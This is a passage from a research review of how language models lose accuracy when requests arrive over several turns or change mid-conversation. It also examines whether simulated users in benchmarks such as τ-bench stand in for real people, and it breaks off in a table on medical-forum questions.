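Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six tasks and ran each instruction ten times in each condition, which produced over 200,000 conversations. GPT-4.1's scores show the general pattern.

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software functions | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
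| Arithmetic | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models, concatenated scores averaged 95.1% of full scores, so rewording lowered scores only slightly. The figure is high partly because the researchers had already removed instructions harmed by rewording, but this filtering makes the comparison with the split condition cleaner. Split scores were lower than full scores in 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task. The exception was Cohere's Command A, which gained 0.2 points on table descriptions.

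The paper reports this loss both as 25 points and as 39%. The 25 points come from its introduction, which gives average scores of 90% for complete requests and 65% for split ones. That drop is only 28% of the starting score, so the change of unit does not fully explain the difference. The paper's table of scores gives lower averages, about 66% and 40%, a drop of 27 points or 40% of the starting score. The 39% is the average of the proportional losses on each task, so a small drop in a low score can count as a large loss. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's fall from 7.6 to 3.4 on summaries counts as a loss of 55%.

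Most of the conversations fitted within 8,000 tokens, so long inputs can't explain the losses. Splitting a task across several messages doesn't by itself make it harder, either. In a seventh task, each message added two German sentences to translate, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did no worse than when they received the whole text at once. The agent could translate the new sentences without changing its earlier translations, whereas a new fact about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

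### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues also asked whether the models had lost the ability to do the tasks or had become less consistent. If S₁ to S_N are a model's scores in N runs of the same instruction, their three measures are:

- average performance, P = (S₁ + … + S_N)/N
- aptitude, A = the 90th percentile of the scores
- unreliability, U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

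Suppose a model attempts ten instructions ten times each, and every attempt scores 0 or 100. The researchers calculate aptitude and unreliability for each instruction, then average each measure across the ten instructions.

| Results | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine instructions always succeed, one always fails | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Six always succeed, four always fail | 60 | 60 | 0 |
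| Nine succeed in six or seven runs out of ten, one always fails | 60 | 90 | 90 |

The second and third models have the same average, but the third can do almost every task in its best runs. The real results were more like the third model's. Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112% from the full to the split condition. With split requests, the 90th and 10th percentile scores differed by about 50 points on average.

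The paper describes the loss of aptitude as minor, but four of the six tasks allow only success or failure, and aptitude measures those coarsely. An instruction that succeeds in two runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, and so does one that succeeds in eight. A model's chance of success can therefore fall from 80% to 20% without changing either measure. The small drop in aptitude shows that models could still get most answers right occasionally, but not how likely a user who asks once is to get a right answer.

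Making the models less random did not solve the problem. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. Lowering it from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability on complete requests from 17.8 to 2.8 points, but unreliability on split requests stayed at about 30. A small difference in an early reply can change how the rest of the conversation goes.

Splitting a request into two messages increased unreliability more than splitting it further from two into eight. In an experiment with 31 instructions, GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points when the whole request came in one message, 49 when it came in two and 71 when it came in eight.

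### Early answers and repeated requests

Laban and colleagues' explanation is that models answer too soon, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on those answers when new details arrive. In programming and arithmetic, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first answered in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it first answered in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, since the problems models answer early may differ from the ones they wait on. Answers also got longer as the conversation went on. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from complete requests, which suggests that they kept parts of earlier attempts.

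If scattered details were the only problem, repeating them should solve it. Two tests checked this on the four tasks with exact scoring. In one, the user repeated all earlier details in every message, and in the other, added a final message that listed everything.

| Model | Full | Concatenated | Split | Repeated in every message | Repeated once at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
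| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

Repeating the details in every message recovered 31% of the gap between full and split for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. The final list recovered about half. It is less realistic, because the software has to know which message will be the last, and the message also included a statement that the agent's earlier answers were wrong. Even so, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than when it received the same list in a new conversation, so something in the earlier exchange was still lowering its score.

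Warning the agent that details would arrive over several turns raised scores by only 1%. The researchers advise users to ask the model to collect everything they have said so far, and then to paste the result into a new conversation.

### A dispute about the cause

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the trouble to models misreading what users mean, not to a loss of capability. They consider it reasonable for a model to guess early, since training rewards helpful answers and often penalises evasive ones. But a user who adds a detail without commenting on the last answer may be dissatisfied with it, and the model takes the lack of objection as approval.

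They separate understanding a request from carrying it out:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C).

C is the conversation so far, R is a response, and the sum runs over every request I that the user might have in mind. The first factor describes how the model responds to a clear request, and the second describes how it interprets the conversation. If a model solves 95% of clear requests but identifies the right request only 60% of the time, and always fails when it misidentifies the request, it succeeds 57% of the time. Liu and colleagues argue that the second factor causes the losses.

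Liu and colleagues also argue that a larger model can't solve the problem, because users leave out information that no model could recover from the conversation alone. This doesn't fit the results of Lost in Conversation, where the user has supplied every piece by the last turn and models do well when they get the same pieces in one message. As further support, Liu and colleagues cite a nearly constant loss of about 60% across models of different sizes. But the models kept roughly 60% of their performance and lost about 40%, and the share they kept varied from 50.5% to 66.1%.

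Liu and colleagues' experiment is more persuasive than their theory. They placed a second language model, the mediator, between the user and the agent to read the conversation and write one complete request for the agent to carry out. Another model wrote a short list of rules for the mediator after comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks. They used the four exactly scored tasks and sent the pieces of each request in a logical order.

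| Model | Full | Split | Split, with mediator | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

(The paper prints an average of 92.7 for GPT-5.2's full requests, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

Forgetting seems to explain little of the loss. For GPT-4o-mini, adding a summary of the conversation raised the score only from 53.6 to 54.7, and Mem0, a system that stores and retrieves facts, raised it to 56.5.

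The mediator's success doesn't settle the dispute, however, because the mediator both gives the agent a clear request and keeps it from seeing its own earlier replies. Under one of the published rules, the mediator must use only what the user said and ignore the agent's responses, which is also what someone who blamed the earlier answers would recommend. The experiment also doesn't show that the mediator can learn individual users' habits, which is part of Liu and colleagues' proposal, because the simulated users all behaved in much the same way.

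Other experiments help separate the two explanations. Li, Li and colleagues found that blanking out the agent's earlier replies barely raises the final score, so removing bad answers is not enough while the request remains in fragments. But scores also stayed low when Laban and colleagues repeated the whole request in every message, so giving the agent a complete request doesn't solve the problem if its earlier answers remain. Scores approached those for the original request only in the concatenated condition, where the fragments arrive in a single turn and there are no earlier answers.

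This comparison combines different models and methods, but it suggests that both explanations are partly right. Models misread requests that arrive in fragments and also stick to their own wrong answers. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) emphasizes the second problem, suggesting that models rely too heavily on earlier incorrect turns.

Training can reduce the losses, so they are not an unavoidable result of how users express themselves. Li (2026), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, rewarded a model for answering correctly and for holding back an answer when it lacked information. The model's score on the Lost in Conversation tests rose from 62.6% to 75.1%. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained a model to keep a short running memory instead of rereading a growing history. Although trained only on split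 GSM8K problems, the model also improved on harder mathematics and on questions about long texts.

### When the user changes the request

In Lost in Conversation, every new detail adds to the same request. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) extends the method to users who change their minds. A user who wants a restaurant in New York might reveal that they are vegan, revise the location to Brooklyn, or switch from finding a restaurant to booking a table. After a switch, the new task keeps some details of the old one, whereas no details carry over when the conversation moves from film reviews to algebra in the study by Gupta and colleagues.

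A conversation like this would normally need a new answer key. Tack and colleagues avoid this by using a benchmark question with a known answer as the user's final request. They then work backwards, inventing wrong details for the user to correct later and earlier tasks that could lead to the final one. For the snowball problem, the user might first ask how many snowballs melt in two hours, say that three melt every 15 minutes, and then correct the three to two. The user would finally ask how long Jay needs to get 60. The correct answer is still five hours, so the benchmark's original checker can mark the agent's answer.

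GPT 5.1 wrote the invented parts and also checked them, for example by testing whether details from an earlier task changed the final answer. These checks don't show that a person reading the whole conversation would always work out the same final request.

The user's messages mostly follow a script, with stock phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". A language model reworded them only in the search tasks, where it could take the agent's last reply into account. The test is therefore largely fixed, though it takes the form of a conversation, and most of the losses occurred without a user who reacts to the agent.

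Each conversation in the main experiment had two reveals, two revisions and two switches. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the single complete question and then for the conversation.

| Model | Arithmetic (200 tasks) | Database queries (100) | Web research (100) | Coding (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
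| GPT 5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

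The arithmetic results are the clearest. GPT 5.5 solved 37 fewer of the 200 problems, far more than chance would explain. It solved three fewer of the 50 coding tasks, which could easily be chance.

The zeros in coding reflect a limit on tool use more than a failure of understanding. Agents could make up to 100 tool calls per turn, for example to search files or run programs. Tack and colleagues report that several agents, including GPT 5.1, reached this limit and ran out of time. Fewer than 4% of calls ran or edited code, and the rest explored the files. The researchers doubled the limit for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, which reached it more readily. The higher limit may partly explain why DeepSeek's coding score did not change, and GPT 5.1 might have scored well above zero with the same limit.

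### Which kind of change does the damage

Tack and colleagues then tested each kind of change separately, using it twice in a conversation. These are GPT 5.5's results.

| Changes in the conversation | Arithmetic | Database queries | Web research | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: one complete question | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Reveals only | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Revisions only | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
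| Switches only | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Revisions and switches | 84.5 | 68 | 54 | 80 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Switching tasks alone lowered scores by 11.5 points in arithmetic and 15 in database queries, much more than revealing details or revising the request did. GPT 5.1 showed the same pattern on both. The table doesn't fully support Tack and colleagues' conclusion that switching is consistently the hardest change. In web research, GPT 5.5 lost 19 points when the user only revealed details and 3 when the user only switched tasks. It also did better with all three kinds of change together than with revealed details alone. With 100 questions, some of these differences must be noise.

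The researchers also controlled for conversation length. GPT 5.1 solved 87% of the arithmetic problems in four-turn conversations with one change of each kind. It solved 87.5% when the conversations had three more turns that only repeated earlier messages, so the extra turns alone did no visible harm. With two changes of each kind, also in seven turns, it solved 82%. The extra changes plausibly lowered the score, but the difference between the two seven-turn conditions is only 11 problems out of 200.

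To find out where the agent went wrong, Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 after each turn to state what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time after two reveals and 96% after two revisions, but only 82% after two switches. When every message included a correct reminder of the current request, GPT 5.5's score on database queries with switches rose from 65% to 75%, close to the 80% it achieved with a single complete question. Much of the drop in performance from switching therefore seems to come from losing track of which details still apply, which supports Liu and colleagues' emphasis on interpretation.

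More reasoning before each reply made almost no difference to GPT 5.1. Training helped a small model, Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy rose from 64% to 76% on arithmetic requests that changed during the conversation, with no loss on complete requests. Its training conversations were built the same way as the test's, so part of the gain may come from learning the test's format.

Scoring only the final request misses another kind of failure, where a change breaks something that used to work. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed 542 programming tasks through eight turns of changing requirements. Across six models, 40% to 73% of the tasks lost behaviour that had been correct earlier. The largest losses usually came at the second or third turn, and later turns rarely repaired them.

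### Changing goals in customer service

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) studies goal changes with a simulated user who responds to the agent. Its 315 tasks come from banking, airlines and retail. A bank customer might ask to unlock a card and, once the agent has helped, dispute a payment. The user follows a list of goals in a set order and often announces each change. There are five types of user, ranging from patient to suspicious.

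The benchmark counts how many turns after a goal change the agent takes to acknowledge the new goal, to use a relevant tool and to achieve the goal. If the goal changes at turn 10 and the agent does these things at turns 12, 13 and 15, the results are 2, 3 and 5. An agent counts as having recovered if it acknowledges the new goal and does not transfer the user to a human, even if it never achieves the goal. In the new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of goal changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. Claude recovered less often than GPT-4o but had a higher overall task score, 69.9% against 59.5%.

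AgentChangeBench doesn't show how much a change of goal lowers performance, because it has no matching tasks with a fixed goal. GPT-4o scored 59.5% on the new airline tasks and 64.8% on those taken from an older benchmark, while Claude scored higher on the new ones, 69.9% against 60.4%. The two sets contain different tasks, so either difference could come from the tasks themselves.

### Whether the gap is closing

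Models probably lose less accuracy than they used to when users reveal a request gradually. On the four exactly scored tasks in Lost in Conversation, GPT-4.1 had the highest average of the 15 models on split requests, at 63%, which was 31 points below its 94% on complete ones. When Ganz and colleagues sent the pieces of the same tasks in a fixed order, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol both averaged about 82%. Scores on the complete requests can't exceed 100%, so these models lost at most about 18 points. The comparison is rough because Ganz and colleagues asked for a set answer format, which may have made the test easier, and scored only the last answer, which made it stricter.

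Progress has been uneven, though, and the size of the gap depends heavily on how the tester splits the request. GPT-5.2 lost 43 points in Liu and colleagues' version, more than GPT-4.1 had lost in the original. On arithmetic alone, it fell from 94.5% to 69.6%. But when Tack and colleagues only revealed details over three turns, using problems from the same collection, GPT 5.1 lost one point and GPT 5.5 lost three. Their first message always contained at least one detail besides the question, whereas Lost in Conversation often begins with little more than a vague goal.

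*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested agents that look up documents before answering and found that splitting a question into conversational clues made them less accurate and less reliable. But at least one model kept nearly all of its original performance, and with some retrieval methods, gathering the clues into a single question fully restored performance.

Progress is less evident when users change what they want. In Tack and colleagues' arithmetic conversations, GPT 5.1 scored 82%, GPT 5.2 83% and GPT 5.5 80.5%, although all three answered at least 98% of the complete questions correctly. GPT 5.5 lost fewer points than GPT 5.1 in web research (8 against 15) but more in database queries (9 against 6). Newer models have since appeared, and training on such conversations helped even a small model, so these results may not describe the best agents at the end of 2026.

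## Whether simulated users stand in for real people

A language model plays the user in most interactive tests, so the results apply to real use only if the model behaves enough like a person. Researchers have checked this most closely on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2024.

### A customer with private instructions

τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each one, a simulated customer follows instructions that the agent can't see. One customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a model with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with a coloured backlight, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The agent has a database, software tools for searching and changing it, and a written policy that it must follow.

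A run succeeds if the database ends in exactly the expected state and the agent's messages contain whatever information the instructions ask for. A program checks both conditions, so no language model has to grade the conversation. Later audits found faults in some tasks, but these faults matter less when researchers compare different users on the same tasks.

An agent may handle a request correctly once and fail the next time. τ-bench therefore also reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If pₜ is the chance of success on task t and there are N tasks,

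pass^k = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + p_Nᵏ)/N.

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a pass^4 of 41%. An agent that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest has the same average success rate, but its pass^4 is 80%. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports pass^2 for programming agents. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 63% of runs and solved 52% of tasks in both runs. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only about 40% of them in both runs, so it must solve some tasks much more reliably than others.

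The simulated user's messages also vary between attempts. A low pass^k can therefore come from an inconsistent agent, an inconsistent user or both.

### 451 people in the customer's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States to read the instructions and play the customer in place of a simulator. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers.

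Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them compare behaviour: the style of the messages, how the user gives out information, how the user handles uncertainty and clarification, and how the user reacts when things go wrong. Software counts features such as polite words and very short messages, and scores each feature as

100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H),

where M is the simulator's value and H is the value for people. For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, but only 1.0% of GPT-4o's did, which gives a score of 6.7.

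Another component compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real users. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, find the gap between the two rates at each level, and average the gaps, weighting each level by its number of tasks. This calibration error includes differences that cancel out in the overall success rate. If a simulator raises success by 10 points on easy tasks and lowers it by 10 on an equal number of hard ones, the overall rate is right but the calibration error is 10 points. The index uses 100 minus this error. The last component compares the ratings that people and models give the agent afterwards.

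| | People | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 26.4 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 48.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 72.7 |
| Calibration error, in points | 8.1 | 11.9 | 17.2 | 8.1 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 60.3 |

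DeepSeek V3.1 was the best simulator, at 76.0. People score 92.7 instead of 100 because the three groups also differed from one another.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the lowest scores on the index, but its calibration error was the smallest of the 31 simulators and no larger than the error between groups of people. It would have been a better choice than DeepSeek for estimating GPT-5.2's success on these tasks, even though it wrote much less like a person.

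### Why a cooperative customer makes the test easier

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. It was lower with the four models trained specifically to imitate people or characters, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following the instructions, not to greater realism.

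One task shows how a cooperative user can help the agent. The customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and postcode. A real person playing the customer answered only "Daiki Johnson 80273", had to try again after a login error, and later couldn't say which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and postcode in full sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. It needed three turns, compared with the person's eight. With GPT-4o, the agent had fewer fragments to interpret and fewer chances to make a mistake.

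Simulated users also tended to give more of the details at the start and to complain less when the agent made a mistake. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. The simulated user in Lost in Conversation avoids part of this problem by revealing only one detail at a time.

Cooperation is a plausible cause of the higher success rates, but the study doesn't prove it. Making a simulator less agreeable does not reliably make its results more accurate. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, some of its behaviour became more human, but its calibration error on the 50 tasks they tried rose from 18 to 29 points.

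Success with real people also depends on who judges it. The people playing the customer considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check successful, and 33% of those that passed unsuccessful or only partly successful. Together, these figures imply that the participants and the check disagreed in nearly half of all conversations. Some disagreement is expected, because an agent that correctly refuses a forbidden request can pass the check without giving the customer what they asked for. The agent's 63.6% success rate is the share of conversations that passed the check, and shouldn't be read as the share of satisfied customers. The participants were also acting out someone else's problem, and people with a real refund at stake might behave differently.

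### Different people, different errors

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether one simulated user can represent different groups of people. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each person did four of 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent.

The American participants described themselves as either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The table shows how often the agent succeeded with each group, and the calibration error, in points, when GPT-4o played the user.

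| Age | Success, Standard American English | Success, African American Vernacular English | Error, Standard American English | Error, African American Vernacular English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55+ | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |

The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. With simulated users the agent succeeded on 50.0% of tasks, which is close to the average for speakers of Standard American English but more than 10 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Race and dialect went together in this sample, so the researchers couldn't separate their effects. The oldest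 group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people, which makes its low figure less certain. Participants outside the United States were all aged 18 to 34. The agent succeeded on 46.2% of tasks for participants in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, and the differences between these countries were not statistically significant. The calibration error was 18.9 points for India, 15.6 for Kenya and 17.6 for Nigeria.

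Seshadri and colleagues also report that the simulated user makes hard tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with the simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with 39.0% of American participants.

Part of this pattern may be an artefact. The researchers sorted the tasks by the results of five simulated runs and used the same results as the simulated success rates. A task with a true success rate of 30% will fail all five runs about one time in six, and will then appear in the group with a rate of zero. Even people who behaved exactly like the simulator would succeed on it 30% of the time. The comparison between dialects doesn't have this problem, because both groups did the same tasks.

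The average success rate of 50.0% also looks fairly stable. It ranged from 46.7% to 55.6% when the researchers reran the tasks with different instructions for the simulated user. These changes did not reduce calibration error for every group. Telling the simulated user that it was from Mumbai reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but telling it that it was from Nairobi increased the error for Kenyans by 8.6 points.

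### Passing for a person

SWE-Together gives a more favourable picture of simulated users. Wu and colleagues built 109 programming tasks from recordings of real people working with coding agents. For each task, a language model plays the original user. The model is given what that person wanted and what prompted each of their messages, and it sends a message only when something similar happens with the new agent.

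The researchers showed four judges pairs of sessions, one with the real user and one with the simulated user, and asked which was real. Over 312 judgments, the judges picked the simulated session as the real one 46% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. The 95% interval runs from 40.5% to 51.6%, so the judges may have been able to tell the difference slightly or not at all. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats 312 judgments by four people as independent.

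Wu and colleagues did not have people repeat the tasks with the new agents, so the result doesn't show that the agents would score the same with real users. A judge reading a finished conversation can assess only whether a person might have written it, while the agent's score depends on what the user reveals, when they reveal it and what work they accept. The simulated users in SWE-Together conveyed only about 73% of the original users' requests, by the researchers' weighted measure, and a conversation can look natural even when a request is missing.

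*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* gives an example of natural replies that are useless for evaluation. A user wanted a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent produced both images, and another only wrote prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) measures both how closely simulated users resemble people and how closely an agent's success rate with them matches its rate with people. When GPT-5.4 Mini played a τ-bench customer without a persona, a judging model could nearly always distinguish it from a person, yet the agent's success rate was only 9 points away from its rate with people. PPol, a method that writes personas for the simulated user, made it much harder to distinguish from a person, but the gap in success rate grew to 22 points.

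### Attempts to calibrate simulators

Researchers have recently tried to build simulators that reproduce both people's style and the results agents get with people. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, trained a small model on human conversations, including some in which users had reported why they sent each message. They also trained it to show 13 difficult behaviours, such as withholding its criteria or gradually asking for more. On τ-bench, its calibration error was 6.9 points, compared with 18.8 when GPT-5.5 simulated the user.

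The real-user figures behind this comparison may come from an older agent. Phan and colleagues give a success rate of 63.6% for a GPT-5.5 agent with real users, the same rate that Zhou and colleagues reported for GPT-5.2. If both figures come from the same conversations, the comparison is between GPT-5.5 with simulated users and GPT-5.2 with real ones. A simulator that matched 63.6% might then make the tasks harder for GPT-5.5 than real users would, and some of the other simulators' apparent error would be due to GPT-5.5 being the better agent.

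Kantharuban and Mueller developed CUE, a method that turns the behaviour in recorded conversations into written instructions for a simulated user. They compared it with 483 human conversations from the study by Zhou and colleagues; the agent succeeded in 61% of them. The table shows the error in the overall success rate, in percentage points, for CUE and for RealUserSim, an earlier method that also extracts personas from real conversations.

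| Model playing the user | No persona | RealUserSim | CUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 31 | 12 |

CUE helped a great deal with Gemini, made almost no difference with GPT-5.4 Mini and made things worse with Llama. It was not very good at predicting which individual conversations would succeed, even when it had the original person's conversation to imitate. Its best score was 0.62, compared with about 0.5 for random guesses with the right overall success rate.

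Common measures of simulator quality miss serious faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as dropping requirements, stopping early or favouring one agent, and tested whether existing measures could detect them. The measures from three earlier projects, including SWE-Together, detected five or six of the ten. None detected favouritism, and their combined scores were higher for simulated users who accepted broken work than for unaltered ones. The paper's own measures detected all ten faults, but the same researchers designed both the measures and the faults, and they counted a drop in any one measure as a detection.

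### Whether fixed tests predict results with people

A flawed simulator could still be better than a fixed test if the fixed test's scores are even less informative about real use. Two studies compared what a model can do alone with what people achieve when they use it.

In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 participants medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any other source the participant liked. When the models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the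 group without an assigned model.

The models had the same medical knowledge when real people used them, but those people had to decide which symptoms to mention and which of the model's suggestions to believe. The direct test skips both steps because it gives the model the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition about 61% of the time, so they reproduced only a little over half of the drop between the direct test and the test with real people.

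*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) made a similar comparison using 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. People received a question and talked to GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B before answering. Across 7,336 conversations, a model's accuracy when it answered alone poorly predicted the accuracy of people working with it, and the two differed significantly in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning.

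Chang and colleagues then trained a simulated user on part of their human data. On questions it had not seen, training raised the correlation between its results and the human ones by more than 20 points on a scale of 100. This is encouraging, but those questions came from the same study, so the result doesn't show that the simulator would work for another kind of task or for much newer models.

In both studies, the person gives the final answer. In τ-bench, by contrast, the agent changes the database itself, so a customer who misunderstands its explanation may still get the right refund. The large losses in the medical study therefore probably don't apply to customer service, but they show that a score on a static benchmark can differ greatly from the result that matters to users.

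### Comparing agents, estimating success and finding failures

A simulator can exaggerate agents' success and still rank them correctly if it inflates all their scores by a similar amount. The τ-bench studies with people can't show whether this happens, because each used only one agent with human participants. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* tests this more directly, using nine agents that help users make things such as web apps and designs. It compares rankings from six simulators with one based on about 1,000 real sessions per agent.

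The best simulator for ranking agents came from an earlier project, SimulatorArena. Its ranking of the nine agents had a correlation of 0.67 with the ranking from real users. Assuming no ties, it ordered 30 of the 36 pairs of agents correctly and reversed six. Another simulator, based on Claude Sonnet 5, resembled real users more closely but reversed ten pairs. MIMESIS had the lowest ranking score of the six simulators, despite its low calibration error on τ-bench. It received only a goal and the agent's text, which may have put it at a disadvantage in judging a design or an app.

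The ranking based on real users also has a weakness, because a language model inferred their satisfaction from their messages, and the same model labelled the simulated users' reactions. Even so, simulated users seem good enough to find large differences between agents. Small differences need confirmation, preferably with several simulators and then with people.

To estimate how often an agent will succeed in use, a simulator must reproduce success rates as well as rankings, and do so for the people who will use the agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing broadly with simulated users and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain, which avoids the expense of a full human study. Results from the smaller set can also correct the estimate. If an agent succeeds on 80% of all tasks in simulation, and on the smaller set it scores 78% with simulated users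 and 65% with people, subtracting the 13-point gap gives a reasonable estimate of 67% for real users. That correction applies only to this agent and to people like those who took part. Without human data, the simulated rate is only a score on a particular test, like a score on a static benchmark.

Simulated users are most useful for finding failures, because a single conversation can reveal one. If an agent cancels the wrong order after a clear request, the mistake is real no matter who made the request. But the tester has to check that the request was clear. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations and found that the simulated user alone was to blame in 18 of them. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) addresses this problem for simulated users built to find an agent's weaknesses. It counts a required detail as covered only if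 the user states, confirms or agrees to it before the agent supplies it, which helps separate the agent's mistakes from the user's omissions.

A search with simulated users will miss some failures that people cause. In 45 failed conversations with real participants, Seshadri and colleagues blamed the user alone in 28 and the agent alone in 11. In the failed conversations with simulated users, they blamed the agent alone in 22. Many of the human failures happened because people misunderstood something or did only part of what the task required. A good agent might have prevented some of them by asking a clearer question, but it has no reason to do so when a simulated customer understands everything.

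## Whether a different test changes which system comes out ahead

If every system's score drops by a similar amount in conversation, a static benchmark can overstate performance and still rank the systems correctly. Several studies make it possible to check how often the drops differ enough to change the ranking.

### How systems change places

For *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected threads from a Reddit forum where patients ask verified physicians questions. They gave five models the patients' questions from 238 threads, one at a time, and kept each model's own replies in the conversation history. GPT-4o compared every reply with the physician's and scored it 100 if correct, 50 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. The last column shows scores from a separate run in which the physician's earlier replies replaced the model's own.

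| Model | First question | Third question | Points lost | Third question, physician's replies in the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 16.2 | 50.0 |
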